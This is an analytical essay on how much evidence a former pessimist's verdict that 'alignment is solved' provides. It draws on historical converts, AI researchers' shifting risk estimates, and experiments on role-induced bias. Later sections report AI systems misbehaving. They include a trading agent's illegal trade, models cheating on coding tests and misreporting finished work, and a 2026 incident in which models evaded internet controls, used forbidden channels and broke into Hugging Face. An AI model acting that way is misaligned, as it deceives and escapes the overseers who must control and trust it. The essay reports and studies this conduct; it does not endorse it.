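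Watts had a point about the testimony, because Muller had described a result based on 2% of the data. But his promise, as Skeptical Science quotes it, did not depend on peer review. He also had other evidence. Berkeley Earth had used his own team's ratings to separate good stations from bad, and found that a poorly placed thermometer may read too high without showing faster warming over time. A 2011 paper that Watts co-wrote had also found that placement had little effect on the trend.

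Peer review came after a long delay. One journal refused to send the paper with the group's main results out for review until the group had published a separate paper on its methods, so the group turned to a new journal, which took about three months. A critic could have objected to the choice of journal.

Watts's refusal is poor evidence against the temperature record. The test used his own data and a method he had praised, yet he rejected the result, so he probably would have rejected it whether or not it was right. Similarly, if a pessimist promised to accept the result of an alignment test and then refused, that would not show that alignment was unsolved. Listeners would first need to know whether the pessimist objected to a flaw in the test or only to its result.

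### Mark Lynas and genetically modified crops

Lynas, a British environmentalist, was a real opponent of genetically modified (GM) crops, at least in what he did: he had spent several years ripping them up. In January 2013 he told a farming conference in Oxford that he was sorry for this and for helping to start the movement against GM crops in the mid-1990s (Lynas, 2013). *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against the technology, doubts that he had been so important and complains that the media are drawn to ideological U-turns "like moths to a flame". But his pulling up the crops clearly shows that he opposed them, whether or not he led the movement.

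Mark Lynas's account of how he changed sides is unusually specific. The Packer's *Ex-GMO Foe Mark Lynas Defends Commercial Agriculture* reports that in 2008 he wrote a newspaper article against GM crops, which readers criticised heavily online. He then decided to look into the research. He had already written books on climate change using scientific sources, and realised he had never applied the same standard to GM crops.

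By his own account, he had not based his opposition on research, so ordinary studies may have been enough to change his mind once he read them. This makes his conversion easier to believe, but also weaker evidence.

The central safety claim in Lynas's speech, quoted in ISAAA's *Environmental Activist Apologizes for his Anti-biotech Role*, was that people had eaten three trillion GM meals over 15 years without one substantiated case of harm. He ran no trial and collected no data. The Belfer Center commentary *Persecuting Biotechnology* said that apologies like his help to signal a shift in the balance of evidence. If so, the signal came late, because the research was already available to anyone who looked. A listener who had already taken that research into account should not have counted it again because Lynas had now read it too.

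Listeners who had not read the research learned from him that a hostile reader had gone to it looking for support and come away convinced. That is a modest reason to think the research could persuade people who did not already like the technology. He also got people to listen. When researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center showed Americans clips of the speech, his change of mind made the argument seem stronger but did not make him seem more credible.

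Nothing in the accounts of his change suggests he was paid. As an author, he had something to gain from the speech's national press coverage, but that would be true of almost anyone who makes a public apology.

Lynas declared that "the GM debate is over", a much broader claim than his evidence supported. In Farming News' *GM debate flares up in Oxford*, Tom Macmillan of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, replied that British farm trials had found GM crops worse overall for wildlife, and that US pesticide use had risen as weeds and insects became resistant. Both objections could be right even if all three trillion meals were harmless. A pessimist who declared alignment solved might likewise treat a narrow result as settling a broad dispute.

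### Antony Flew and the book in his name

Flew had clearly been an atheist. He was a British philosopher who worked at several universities and wrote over 40 books, two of them in support of atheism, according to Naulty's (2009) *Review of Antony Flew (with Roy Abraham Varghese), There is a God*. An acquaintance writing in Christianity Today recalled that Flew still called himself an atheist in spring 2003. By early 2004, Flew had become a deist, someone who believes a god exists but does not intervene in the world or reveal himself to people.

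Flew gave the most credit to Aristotle, whom he was partly reading for the first time. He also named Gerald Schroeder, an Israeli physicist, and Roy Abraham Varghese, a Christian writer. The Panda's Thumb's *Yet More on Antony Flew's "Conversion"* (2007) recounts that he later withdrew his acceptance of Schroeder's argument but went on believing in a god. The blog defends the teaching of evolution and had no sympathy for Flew's new view. If one of a person's stated reasons collapses and their confidence hardly moves, either their other reasons mattered more or the stated reasons were never what convinced them. In Flew's case the other reasons may have been enough. But Aristotle's arguments, though new to Flew, were familiar to almost everyone else in the debate, because philosophers had been weighing them for more than two thousand years.

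The bigger dispute began in 2007 with *There Is a God*, a popular book published under the names of Flew and Roy Varghese. Mark Oppenheimer visited Flew, then 84, on two consecutive days for his New York Times article *The Turning of an Atheist* (2007). According to GetReligion's *Antony Flew brings deism back* (2007), Oppenheimer found that Flew had serious memory problems and argued that evangelical authors were exploiting an old man. Flew told him that the book was "really Roy's doing" and that he was too old for such work. Stuertz, in *There Is a God. Or Is There?*, reports that Varghese admitted that the book was his idea and that he had done all the original writing. Varghese said that he had worked from interviews and letters, that Flew had approved the finished text, and that Flew was well in mind and body. Christianity Today's *Doubting Antony Flew* (2007) complained that Oppenheimer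 raised many questions without proving his points.

News of Flew's change of view came out in 2004, three years before the book, so Varghese did not invent it in 2007. But the book is weak evidence of how Flew reasoned, since someone else chose the words and assembled the arguments. Flew's approval of the text also counts for less because he struggled to remember what he had read. Varghese and the publisher stood to gain from a book subtitled *How the World's Most Notorious Atheist Changed His Mind*. Even if Flew was entirely sincere, readers would still not know how far the book's arguments were his.

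No later discovery has settled whether Flew was right, because nobody has a test for it. A claim that some method will control AI systems more capable than people could also be hard to test in advance, and listeners would then rely heavily on the speaker's judgement. People came to question Flew's judgement. With an AI researcher, a listener would want to see the reasoning in the researcher's own words, and to know that the researcher could defend it against a well-informed critic without help.

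### Patrick Moore and the word "former"

Moore left Greenpeace in 1986 and has been out of it for much longer than he was an activist there. The Washington Times' *Former Greenpeace insider Patrick Moore who questions climate change* (2014) was later entered into a US House record. In March 2019, President Trump repeated Moore's claim that the climate crisis was "fake science" and called him a co-founder of Greenpeace, as Common Dreams (2019) reported. In July 2022, 36 years after he left, a nuclear society ran the headline *Former Greenpeace director explains his support for nuclear energy* (2022).

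Sources disagree about whether Moore was a founder of Greenpeace. Greenpeace dates its founding to 1970 and says Moore applied in March 1971 to join a protest voyage. DeSmog's *Greenpeace "Founder" Patrick Moore Not a Founder at All* (2014) uses his application letter to make the same case. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, points out that Greenpeace's own website listed him among its "founders and first members" until around 2007, when it removed his name. Both sides had reasons to slant the history, but Greenpeace accepts that he played a significant role in its Canadian branch for several years.

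He had also genuinely opposed the nuclear industry. In 1976 he wrote that its public relations firms could no more be trusted about nuclear power than about toothpaste. Thirty years later he became co-chair of the Clean and Safe Energy Coalition, which the industry's main lobby had set up as part of a public relations campaign. Greenpeace, which is not neutral about him, says he has also been a paid spokesman for timber, mining, chemical and fish-farming companies, and that most of them hired him after Greenpeace had campaigned against them. Snopes gives a similar list of clients and says he left the coalition's leadership in 2013.

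The evidence that changed his mind is harder to find. In the mid-2000s he recommended nuclear power as an answer to global warming because it produced no greenhouse gases. By 2014 he was saying that a couple of degrees of warming would be beneficial, which greatly weakens that argument. He still supported nuclear power in 2022, calling it the safest way to make electricity. People can have several good reasons for one conclusion, but a listener should be more careful when the reasons change and the conclusion still suits the speaker's clients.

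Being paid does not make Moore wrong. Nuclear power may well be safer than its opponents think, and accident records and pollution measurements can show whether it is. Moore's years at Greenpeace are not further evidence of its safety. Some of his claims about the accident record have also been poor. He wrote that the containment building at Three Mile Island, the American plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, had kept radiation from escaping, but Greenpeace quotes a US regulator's fact sheet that describes a significant release.

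Even if Moore's first break with Greenpeace was strong evidence, his later statements of the same views were weaker. A statement from him in favour of nuclear power would have been surprising in 1976, but by 2019 anyone who knew his career would have predicted it. Describing him as "former" encourages listeners to judge him by a leaning he gave up decades earlier, and so to be surprised again each time he repeats himself. Anyone who declared alignment solved could likewise be introduced as a former pessimist long after settling into a new view or job. The declaration should count once, when the person changes sides, and later repetitions should count as the opinion of someone who already thinks alignment is solved.

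### Why famous converts give no success rate

Of the four, only Muller produced something that other people still use, and it would be just as useful if he had never doubted global warming. Lynas relied on other people's studies. Both men's conversions drew attention to evidence that had to be judged on its own merits. If a pessimist declared alignment solved, the lasting contribution would likewise be a method and a set of tests that others could examine.

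Muller's listeners could check his answer against several existing temperature records on the day he announced it, but nobody has a comparable record of methods that worked on AI systems beyond human ability.

Even if everyone agreed on how many of the four turned out to be right, that count wouldn't give even a rough success rate for converts. These four are famous partly because journalists like conversions and partly because someone found each story useful. The list leaves out opponents who studied the evidence and quietly kept their views, as well as most of the people who changed sides, turned out to be wrong and were forgotten.

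Suppose 1,000 people are committed to positions that are wrong, and another 1,000 to positions that are right. If 50 people in the first group change sides and only 1 in the second does, a change of side is 50 times as likely when the person's old position was wrong, which makes it powerful evidence. But if 50 people in each group change sides, a conversion is no evidence that the old position was wrong. Readers could know the same few names in both cases if writers mostly remember the converts who were later vindicated.

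Selection may also bias a list of famous converts toward doubtful cases. Critics have kept retelling the stories of Flew and Moore because they find them embarrassing. To learn how often such converts are right, someone would have to list committed opponents before knowing which of them would change sides, follow all of them, and wait until independent evidence showed who was right.

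## What do AI researchers' own changes of mind show so far?

Nobody has followed a fixed group of AI pessimists to see who changes sides and whether they turn out to be right. But a few well-known researchers have publicly changed their minds, in both directions. David Dalrymple and Adrià Garriga-Alonso became more hopeful in late 2025 and early 2026, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed in 2023. None of the four is on record as declaring alignment solved, but their reasons are recent enough to examine closely.

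### David Dalrymple's new estimate

Dalrymple, known online as davidad, is a software engineer who led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme funds tools for proving mathematically that AI-written software does what it should. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

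*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, by Vals and davidad (David Dalrymple), sets out Dalrymple's reasoning. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Dalrymple thinks this alone gives it a fairly good grasp of what it means to be good or wise, before developers train it to pursue anything. In one kind of later training, an AI model scores answers using written principles, and the scoring model improves too. He believes today's models are not yet as good as they could be, but are close enough for this loop to pull them towards good conduct, so if they keep improving themselves the result will probably be good.

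His argument depends on how developers train their models. Dalrymple still considers AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself and learned nothing from human writing, a compelling example of how to build a capable system with no morals. He also thought that OpenAI's o3 was less aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He believed o3's training had relied heavily on rewards for answers that a computer can check, while Opus 4.5's had relied more on feedback from AI.

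He also believes that independent minds would agree on roughly the same idea of goodness if they reflected long enough. He bases this on an unusual theory about coalitions of minds in different possible worlds, which a commenter under the dialogue called "only a promissory note". Someone who rejects the theory could still accept that models learn a lot about good conduct from human writing, but would have less reason to expect self-improvement to complete their alignment.

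In a second dialogue, Gabriel Alfour and Dalrymple (davidad) tested the evidence harder. Dalrymple pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. He sees this as partly good news, because if bad conduct spreads so easily, the model probably has a general idea of good and bad, and good conduct might spread the same way. Alfour gave the finding almost no weight and objected that nobody had meaningful data on what Claude would do with more power. Dalrymple agreed that he had none, and said his evidence was that the model seemed to have a strong moral sense that humans could recognise, although it did not act on it reliably.

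Other people would find it hard to check Dalrymple's judgment of the models' moral sense. He thinks question-and-answer tests do not capture it at all and Anthropic's misalignment score captures it poorly. In his view, someone with more than 1,000 hours' experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He says talking to the models restored his confidence, which raises the separate worry that they talked him into it.

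He had better public evidence for an earlier change of mind. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he was redirecting his programme because AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected. He could cite measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which had also exceeded expectations. He told Alfour that he had sensed a jump in capabilities in 2024, before anyone could measure it. If so, his impressions deserve some credit, but this is a single success, reported by him, on a question that is easier to measure.

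Dalrymple called 5–8% unacceptable and worth more effort to reduce. He told Alfour that models still often tried to deceive their users, and that he would not use them in critical systems without tools to verify their work. Around the same time, he warned in a Guardian interview that the science needed to guarantee reliable AI would probably not arrive in time, according to Antena 3's Romanian report, *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI. Avertisment sumbru*. Transformer adds that even a 5% chance of extinction would exceed some estimates of the risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

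### How far a factor of 8 to 19 goes

Odds show the size of the move more clearly than percentages. When the estimate falls from 40% to 8%, the odds of extinction fall from 2:3 to 2:23, or by a factor of about 8. When it falls from 50% to 5%, they fall from 1:1 to 1:19, or by a factor of 19.

That is a large change for one person, but it is only about as large as a researcher who started at even odds would need to become 95% sure that alignment was solved. A pessimist who started at 5% would need their odds to rise by a factor of 361. The comparison is rough because extinction and unsolved alignment are different things, but Dalrymple began much closer to the researcher at even odds than to the pessimist.

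To declare alignment solved, he would also have to think the danger was over. If that meant a risk below 1%, he would have to divide his new odds by another 5 to 9, or by about 50 to 90 if it meant a risk below 0.1%. The writer of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also lowered their estimate of doom over about five years, mainly because of how language models turned out, but still guesses that the work on alignment is only 10–20% done and doubts that it will be finished in time.

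Even if Dalrymple put the risk at zero, he would not quite be declaring alignment solved, because his figure covers extinction and not loss of control. He wants to avoid lasting human control over the far future, and wants AI systems to be able to revise their values even against their creators' opinions. He expects that people who reflected for long enough would agree with him. But alignment would still have failed if benevolent machines ran the world against people's wishes without killing anyone.

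His policy views could also make him sound more confident than he is. He now favours faster self-improvement by AI systems, which would be startling from someone who had spent years worrying about them. But he favours it partly because freely available models are already close to dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and manipulation, so he thinks the world needs well-behaved AI quickly to defend itself. He says a pause would have been better in 2023. Someone can hold these views and still think the situation is very dangerous.

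### A return to an older view

Dalrymple's announcement contradicted only his recent record. He told Alfour that from 1999 to 2012 he believed a system that surpassed humans at every kind of thinking would surpass them morally too. Around 2012 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he was not worried about AI risk, in comments he later retracted. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Dalrymple realised that a system could become strategically brilliant without acquiring any wisdom, and he distrusted his old view until 2023. That year he strongly favoured international governance of AI and gave speeches at the Bletchley Park AI summit.

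He now says he was "right the first time" and is tempted to withdraw the retraction. He has only partly returned to his original view, since he still accepts that an AI can be capable without being moral. He has changed his mind about whether this happens in the systems developers actually build.

Dalrymple's comments from 2012 made his change of mind less surprising than it would have seemed to people who knew him only as a pessimist running a safety programme. A person needs less evidence to return to an old belief than to adopt one they never found plausible.

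Suppose two researchers both think AI is dangerous. One used to believe that capable minds naturally become good and still gives that theory a 10% chance, while the other never believed it and gives it 0.1%. Both then see results that are 30 times as likely if the theory is true as if it's false, which raises the former believer's confidence to 77% and the lifelong doubter's to about 3%. To reach 77%, the doubter would need results more than 3,000 times as likely if the theory is true. These numbers are invented, but they show why a listener should infer much weaker evidence when someone returns to an old belief than when someone adopts it for the first time.

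A person can also return to an old view because an objection to it has weakened. AlphaGo had persuaded Dalrymple that his early optimism was wrong. It became a less useful guide to the most capable systems once those were language models trained on human writing. That is a good reason to change one's mind, but the shift was public knowledge, so listeners may already have taken it into account.

Despite his history, the announcement is still some evidence. He knows the pessimistic case from having held it, and he still finds part of it convincing. If a listener put the risk of extinction at 45% and divided the odds by 12, roughly the middle of Dalrymple's range, their estimate would fall to about 6%. If they decided that most of his change of mind came from public facts and a theory he had held before, and so divided the odds by only 2, it would fall to 29%. The smaller change seems more reasonable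 unless the listener has an independent reason to trust his judgement of language models.

A change of job does not explain the new estimate. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) announced on 30 April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. He had led it for almost three years, and ARIA normally appoints programme directors for three. He announced his new estimate before the handover became public. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which mentions an update from May 2026, lists him as a technical adviser. As far as ARIA's pages show, he stayed with a publicly funded agency rather than moving to a developer.

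### Adrià Garriga-Alonso's post and resignation

Garriga-Alonso made a broader claim than Dalrymple. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, written under the name agarriga, he argued that AI systems were already learning to do what their developers intended and that existing tools would probably be enough. He said he was fairly but not fully convinced, and invited readers to attack his argument.

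Garriga-Alonso began with an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A trading agent based on ChatGPT came under pressure to make money, received a tip about a merger and traded on it illegally. He thinks the agent guessed that its bosses wanted this. The behaviour almost disappeared when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged it. He also cited work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained detectors to recognise lies from a model's internal activity and then used them to reward honesty. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

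Models also cheated for reward less than he would have expected, and admitted it when asked. Their written reasoning had never revealed a plan to take over the world, and he thought they could not yet hide one. He therefore expected each well-behaved model to help supervise the next.

Many readers were unconvinced. Some disputed the premise that current models are honest, saying that models regularly invented quotations for them or claimed to have finished tasks they had abandoned. One cited Anthropic's own figures, which showed that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when told not to. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who also thought well of current models, replied that the hard part was still to come.

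Another reader made a similar point about chess programs, which do not play toward good endgames until they can tell which endgames are good. If models cannot yet carry out a takeover, the absence of takeover plans from their reasoning is weak evidence of what more capable models would do. This is a serious problem for Garriga-Alonso's argument, because almost all his evidence comes from systems people can still understand and correct.

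One researcher who followed the same year of results concluded that alignment was at least as hard as before. They were struck by models that cheated and models that recognised when they were being tested. Informed people could evidently draw different conclusions from the same results, so Garriga-Alonso's conclusion reflects his judgement as well as the results.

His conduct gives some reason to believe him sincere. According to Transformer, he quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* by 27 November, before he resigned, so he cannot have acquired the view in a later job. He had also written that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and sense of importance depend on it, and he acted against that incentive by leaving.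 However, a person who finds their work pointless may not give up much by quitting, and the accounts do not describe what he lost.

Garriga-Alonso is a weak example of a converted pessimist. He had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, but many people take such jobs because they think even a small risk of catastrophe is worth reducing. His post gives no earlier estimate of the danger, so readers can't tell how far he moved or whether he had ever thought catastrophe likely.

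### Hinton and Bengio moved the other way

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 both became publicly alarmed about where that work was leading, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Their warnings impressed many people because they seemed to go against the two men's life's work. A pessimist's good news would impress people for the same reason.

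These changes of mind deserve as close a look as Dalrymple's. Hinton and Bengio had mostly thought very capable AI was decades away, and neither had built a career on arguing that it would be safe. They changed their minds largely because of how capable the new language models were, and anyone could try those models. Someone who had used ChatGPT and drawn their own conclusions already had part of the same evidence.

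It is uncertain how much Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because neither had a well-known earlier estimate. The JLW Newsletter (2026) puts Hinton's estimate of the probability of doom at 10–20%, Bengio's at about 20% and LeCun's at less than 0.01%, though such lists often repeat old figures without context. If Hinton had started at 1%, an invented figure, his odds would have risen by a factor of 11 to 25, about as much as Dalrymple's fell.

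Anyone who gave Hinton's alarm extra weight because he had changed his mind should therefore give similar weight to Dalrymple's hope. They may have good reasons to trust one man more, such as better evidence or deeper knowledge of the systems. But they cannot count a change of mind as special evidence only when it supports what they already believe. The same applies to optimists who dismissed Hinton in 2023 and welcomed Dalrymple in 2026.

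Bengio has since moved partway back toward optimism. In January 2026 he was optimistic about his own research, but in May he renewed his warning, which suggests that he has grown more hopeful about a technical method than about whether companies will act safely. Researchers can easily overrate their own methods, so other people's tests of his will matter more than his optimism. Still, he has changed his mind in both directions and given specific reasons each time, as one would expect of someone who follows the evidence.

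### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso formed their hopeful views before the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models, running with reduced safeguards, had communicated through forbidden channels and got around the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI called these actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, and notes that OpenAI apparently discovered its models' part in it several days after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

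The attack changed the mood among people who work on AI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that it had jolted researchers and executives, and that OpenAI had slowed its development of new models. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon "seems spooked". One forum post was titled *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*.

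In September, Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Without an earlier figure from him, it is unclear whether he had changed his estimate. He had spoken well of current models the previous November, but he had also argued then that the hardest problems lay ahead.

The incident counts most directly against Garriga-Alonso's argument. He had written that as models became more capable "they just get better at following developer intent", and that every release seemed to reduce cheating. In July, some of the most capable models cheated on a large scale, in ways their developer had not intended. He could reply that cheating on a test is very different from wanting to take over the world. That would defend his claim that models have no such ambitions, but not his claim that their behaviour improves steadily with capability.

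Dalrymple had partly allowed for something like this. In his dialogue with Alfour, he said that training models to code through a lot of trial and error brought out a cheating personality, and he singled out o3 as a poor result of such methods. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* similarly links the attack to a series of problems at OpenAI. If the fault lay mainly with one company's training, Dalrymple's hopes for differently trained models could still be justified. But the same post mentions that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also broken out onto the internet, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI's methods alone.

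How much Dalrymple should have changed his estimate depends on how strongly he had expected such behaviour. If he had thought an attack like this three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that was not, his estimate of 5–8% should have risen to about 14–21%. If he had thought it equally likely in both worlds, his estimate should have stayed the same. His interviewer, Vals, had proposed discussing what would change his mind about whether models were in the right bowl, but they left that for a later dialogue. Because he did not answer in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the attack should have surprised him.

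One search for each man found no statement made after the attack, so it is unknown whether either revised his view. The lack of a statement is weak evidence that they didn't, since people often revise an estimate without announcing it, and a single search could easily miss a social media post. For now, Dalrymple's 5–8% is best treated as an estimate from January 2026. If he had raised it after July and explained why, his earlier optimism would be more credible, because he would have shown more clearly that he was willing to follow the evidence in either direction.

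## Does a job at an AI developer weaken the verdict?

Neither Dalrymple nor Garriga-Alonso was working for an AI developer when he became more hopeful. Many other people who worry about AI do work for one, since developers have the newest models and employ many alignment researchers. If one of these employees declared alignment solved, critics would point to the employer. But the job could matter in three ways, and only one of them involves anyone changing their mind because of it.

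### Hopeful recruits, changed minds and quiet colleagues

Hopeful people may be more likely to apply to a developer, and developers may be more likely to hire them. Suppose that, of 100 pessimists, 20 are already softening and have a false-verdict rate of 10%, while the other 80 are firm and have a rate of 1%. A developer hires ten of the softening pessimists and four of the firm ones. The average false-verdict rate is then about 7% among those hired and 2% among the rest, even though the job hasn't changed anyone's judgment. A listener who knows only that the speaker is a pessimist who works for a developer should therefore trust the verdict less. A listener who has read the speaker's work up to the week they joined can mostly ignore this effect, because the work shows how firm they were.

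The job may also change what a person sincerely believes. This does raise that person's own false-verdict rate.

Finally, employees may be less free to speak because of confidentiality agreements, shares that would lose value if the company slowed down, or reluctance to embarrass their colleagues. This mainly affects what outsiders can infer from employees who say nothing. If one employee declares alignment solved and fifty colleagues privately disagree but stay silent, outsiders may take their silence for agreement. The false-verdict rate barely changes, because a person who stays silent issues no verdict. An employee who had declared alignment solved and later had doubts might also hesitate to take it back.

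All three would look the same from outside, because in each case a developer's staff would sound more hopeful than other people. Similarly, Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, notes that practising lawyers overrate their own side's chances, but that they also choose which side to work for. Finding out whether a role changes beliefs requires assigning the roles at random.

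### What happens when people get a side at random

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned each student to be either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. Although students earned money or marks for good guesses, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than the defendants they were paired with. The judge had awarded $30,560.

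That was the result for the 26 pairs who only read the file. In the other 23 pairs, each student also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their gap fell to about $4,700, too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs. They also settled out of court 96% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues had found that just telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but apparently thought they themselves were immune.

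Spamann tested how quickly the bias appears and whether training in legal argument prevents it. Over six semesters, 391 law students took part in mock Supreme Court hearings of a real insider trading case. He assigned each of them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a judge. Afterwards they predicted how the real court would rule. More than half of those who argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. The judges were in between. In most semesters the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding some of them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

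Students might be unusually easy to sway, so Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Most of them debated competitively several times a year. The organisers announced a topic, assigned sides at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Debaters proposing the motion rated statements that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters opposing it did. Debaters also gave their own side a better chance of winning the same debate in other rooms, by about 6 points, even though their own skill could make no difference there.

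Neither gap clearly narrowed after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side, although they could then list more opposing arguments. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 did not clearly narrow the gaps either. The effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large the next day. More experienced debaters showed only about half the usual bias about facts, but they were as biased as other debaters about which side had the stronger case.

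These effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may prefer striking results and that laboratory researchers may choose topics likely to produce them. One of the earlier experiments, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), varied when people learned which side they were on. Pairs who knew their sides while they read the evidence disagreed much more than pairs who found out afterwards. A 2019 replication found the same pattern at about half the original size. The bias apparently arises largely while people take in the evidence, because they notice what helps their side. If AI researchers do the same, they should have judged results they studied before joining a developer with less bias than results they first read as employees.

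### How far could a role carry a pessimist?

These effects are easier to compare with a pessimist's change of mind when both are expressed as odds. In Spamann's classes, being on the government's side rather than the defendant's raised the odds that a student would predict a government win more than fourfold. Among the debaters, a 7-point gap around an even chance changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. Both figures compare people on opposite sides, so the difference between either side and a neutral person would be smaller.

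If working at an AI developer multiplied a pessimist's odds that alignment is solved by 4, the evidence would have to multiply those odds by about 90, instead of 361, to move the pessimist from 5% to 95%. If the job multiplied the odds by only 1.3, the evidence would still have to multiply them by about 280. On its own, a factor of 4 would move the pessimist from 5% to 17%, which is far too low to declare alignment solved.

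So an effect of this size could not turn a firm pessimist into a believer without a good deal of real evidence, but it could persuade someone who was already close. A researcher at an AI developer whose evidence justified 83% confidence would feel 95% sure and might announce that alignment was solved, while a university researcher with the same evidence would still be waiting for more.

The comparison is loose, partly because Spamann counted predictions rather than tracking changes in one person's confidence. A larger uncertainty is whether the effect grows over time. If each year in a job multiplied the odds by another 4, a pessimist could go from 5% to 95% in a little over four years with no evidence. Nothing in these experiments suggests growth like that. The gap between the sides was smaller among students who received their roles five days ahead than among those who had half an hour.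 But Spamann did not assign the waiting times at random, and five days is very short compared with a career.

### Researchers are not advocates

The people in these experiments had to argue for a side and try to win, whereas most alignment researchers at a developer have no instruction to argue that alignment is solved. But Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly by collecting more arguments for their own side than for the other, and a job could have the same effect if it involves collecting arguments for one side. Someone who drafts the case for releasing a new model spends months gathering reasons to think it is safe, while someone whose task is to make the model misbehave gathers failures, which may push them towards pessimism. If both declared alignment solved, the second would deserve more trust, even though they had the same employer and perhaps the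 same pay.

Researchers also differ from the students in ways that could strengthen the effect. They chose their side, stay for years and make friends there. They have no equivalent of the judge's ruling in the lawsuit experiment to show them that they guessed badly.

A pessimist's long experience may offer little protection against bias. To declare alignment solved is to judge the overall strength of a case, and experienced debaters did no better than novices at that kind of judgement. It is also little reassurance if a researcher says "I know my job could bias me", since neither warnings nor reminders helped the students. Writing down the weak points in their own case did help, so a solved verdict would be more credible if the researcher had set out the best objections to it in detail before reaching a conclusion.

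### The prospect of a job

The prospect of a job can influence people's judgement. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but showed no such favour to the other companies they covered.

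This could mean that the analysts wanted a job with the companies, or that they honestly thought too well of certain companies and those companies noticed. A similar case gives a reason to suspect the first explanation. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them but did not. Firms' hiring choices cannot explain the leniency towards firms that did not hire the examiners.

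Analysts and examiners could do a particular company a valuable favour, whereas a verdict that alignment is solved would help every developer at once, so the incentive to please a single employer is weaker. It is also unclear whether developers want recruits to sound optimistic. Still, a verdict from someone who joins a developer a few months later should be counted separately from verdicts by people who never wanted such a job.

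### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full account of his reasons for joining an AI developer. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, and had written there about why advanced AI might seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), he said he would soon start helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

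In the post, Carlsmith put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought his new employer, Anthropic, might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence. He described the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem, and wrote that thinking it through had "increased my pessimism about the situation". He also wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to do what Anthropic was doing. He took the job because he thought he could do some good there and would learn how the work was done in practice.

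Carlsmith became more pessimistic and then joined Anthropic, so hope did not lead him there, at least by his own account. If he ever declared alignment solved, listeners could compare the declaration with a long statement of what he believed two weeks before he started, which is a clearer record than most people leave when they change jobs.

He also discussed whether the job would change his views. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the opinions around them, and thought a developer might be an echo chamber. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. His agreement with Anthropic required approval for public writing about his work there but otherwise let him write freely in his own name. He would regard losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. But he declined to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions,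 because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

That refusal is reasonable, because a person who treated every change of mind as a symptom of their job could never learn anything from the job. But if Carlsmith became more hopeful after three years, outsiders would not know whether he had seen convincing evidence or had been swayed by hopeful people around him. He could not settle the question for them, because he might not know either.

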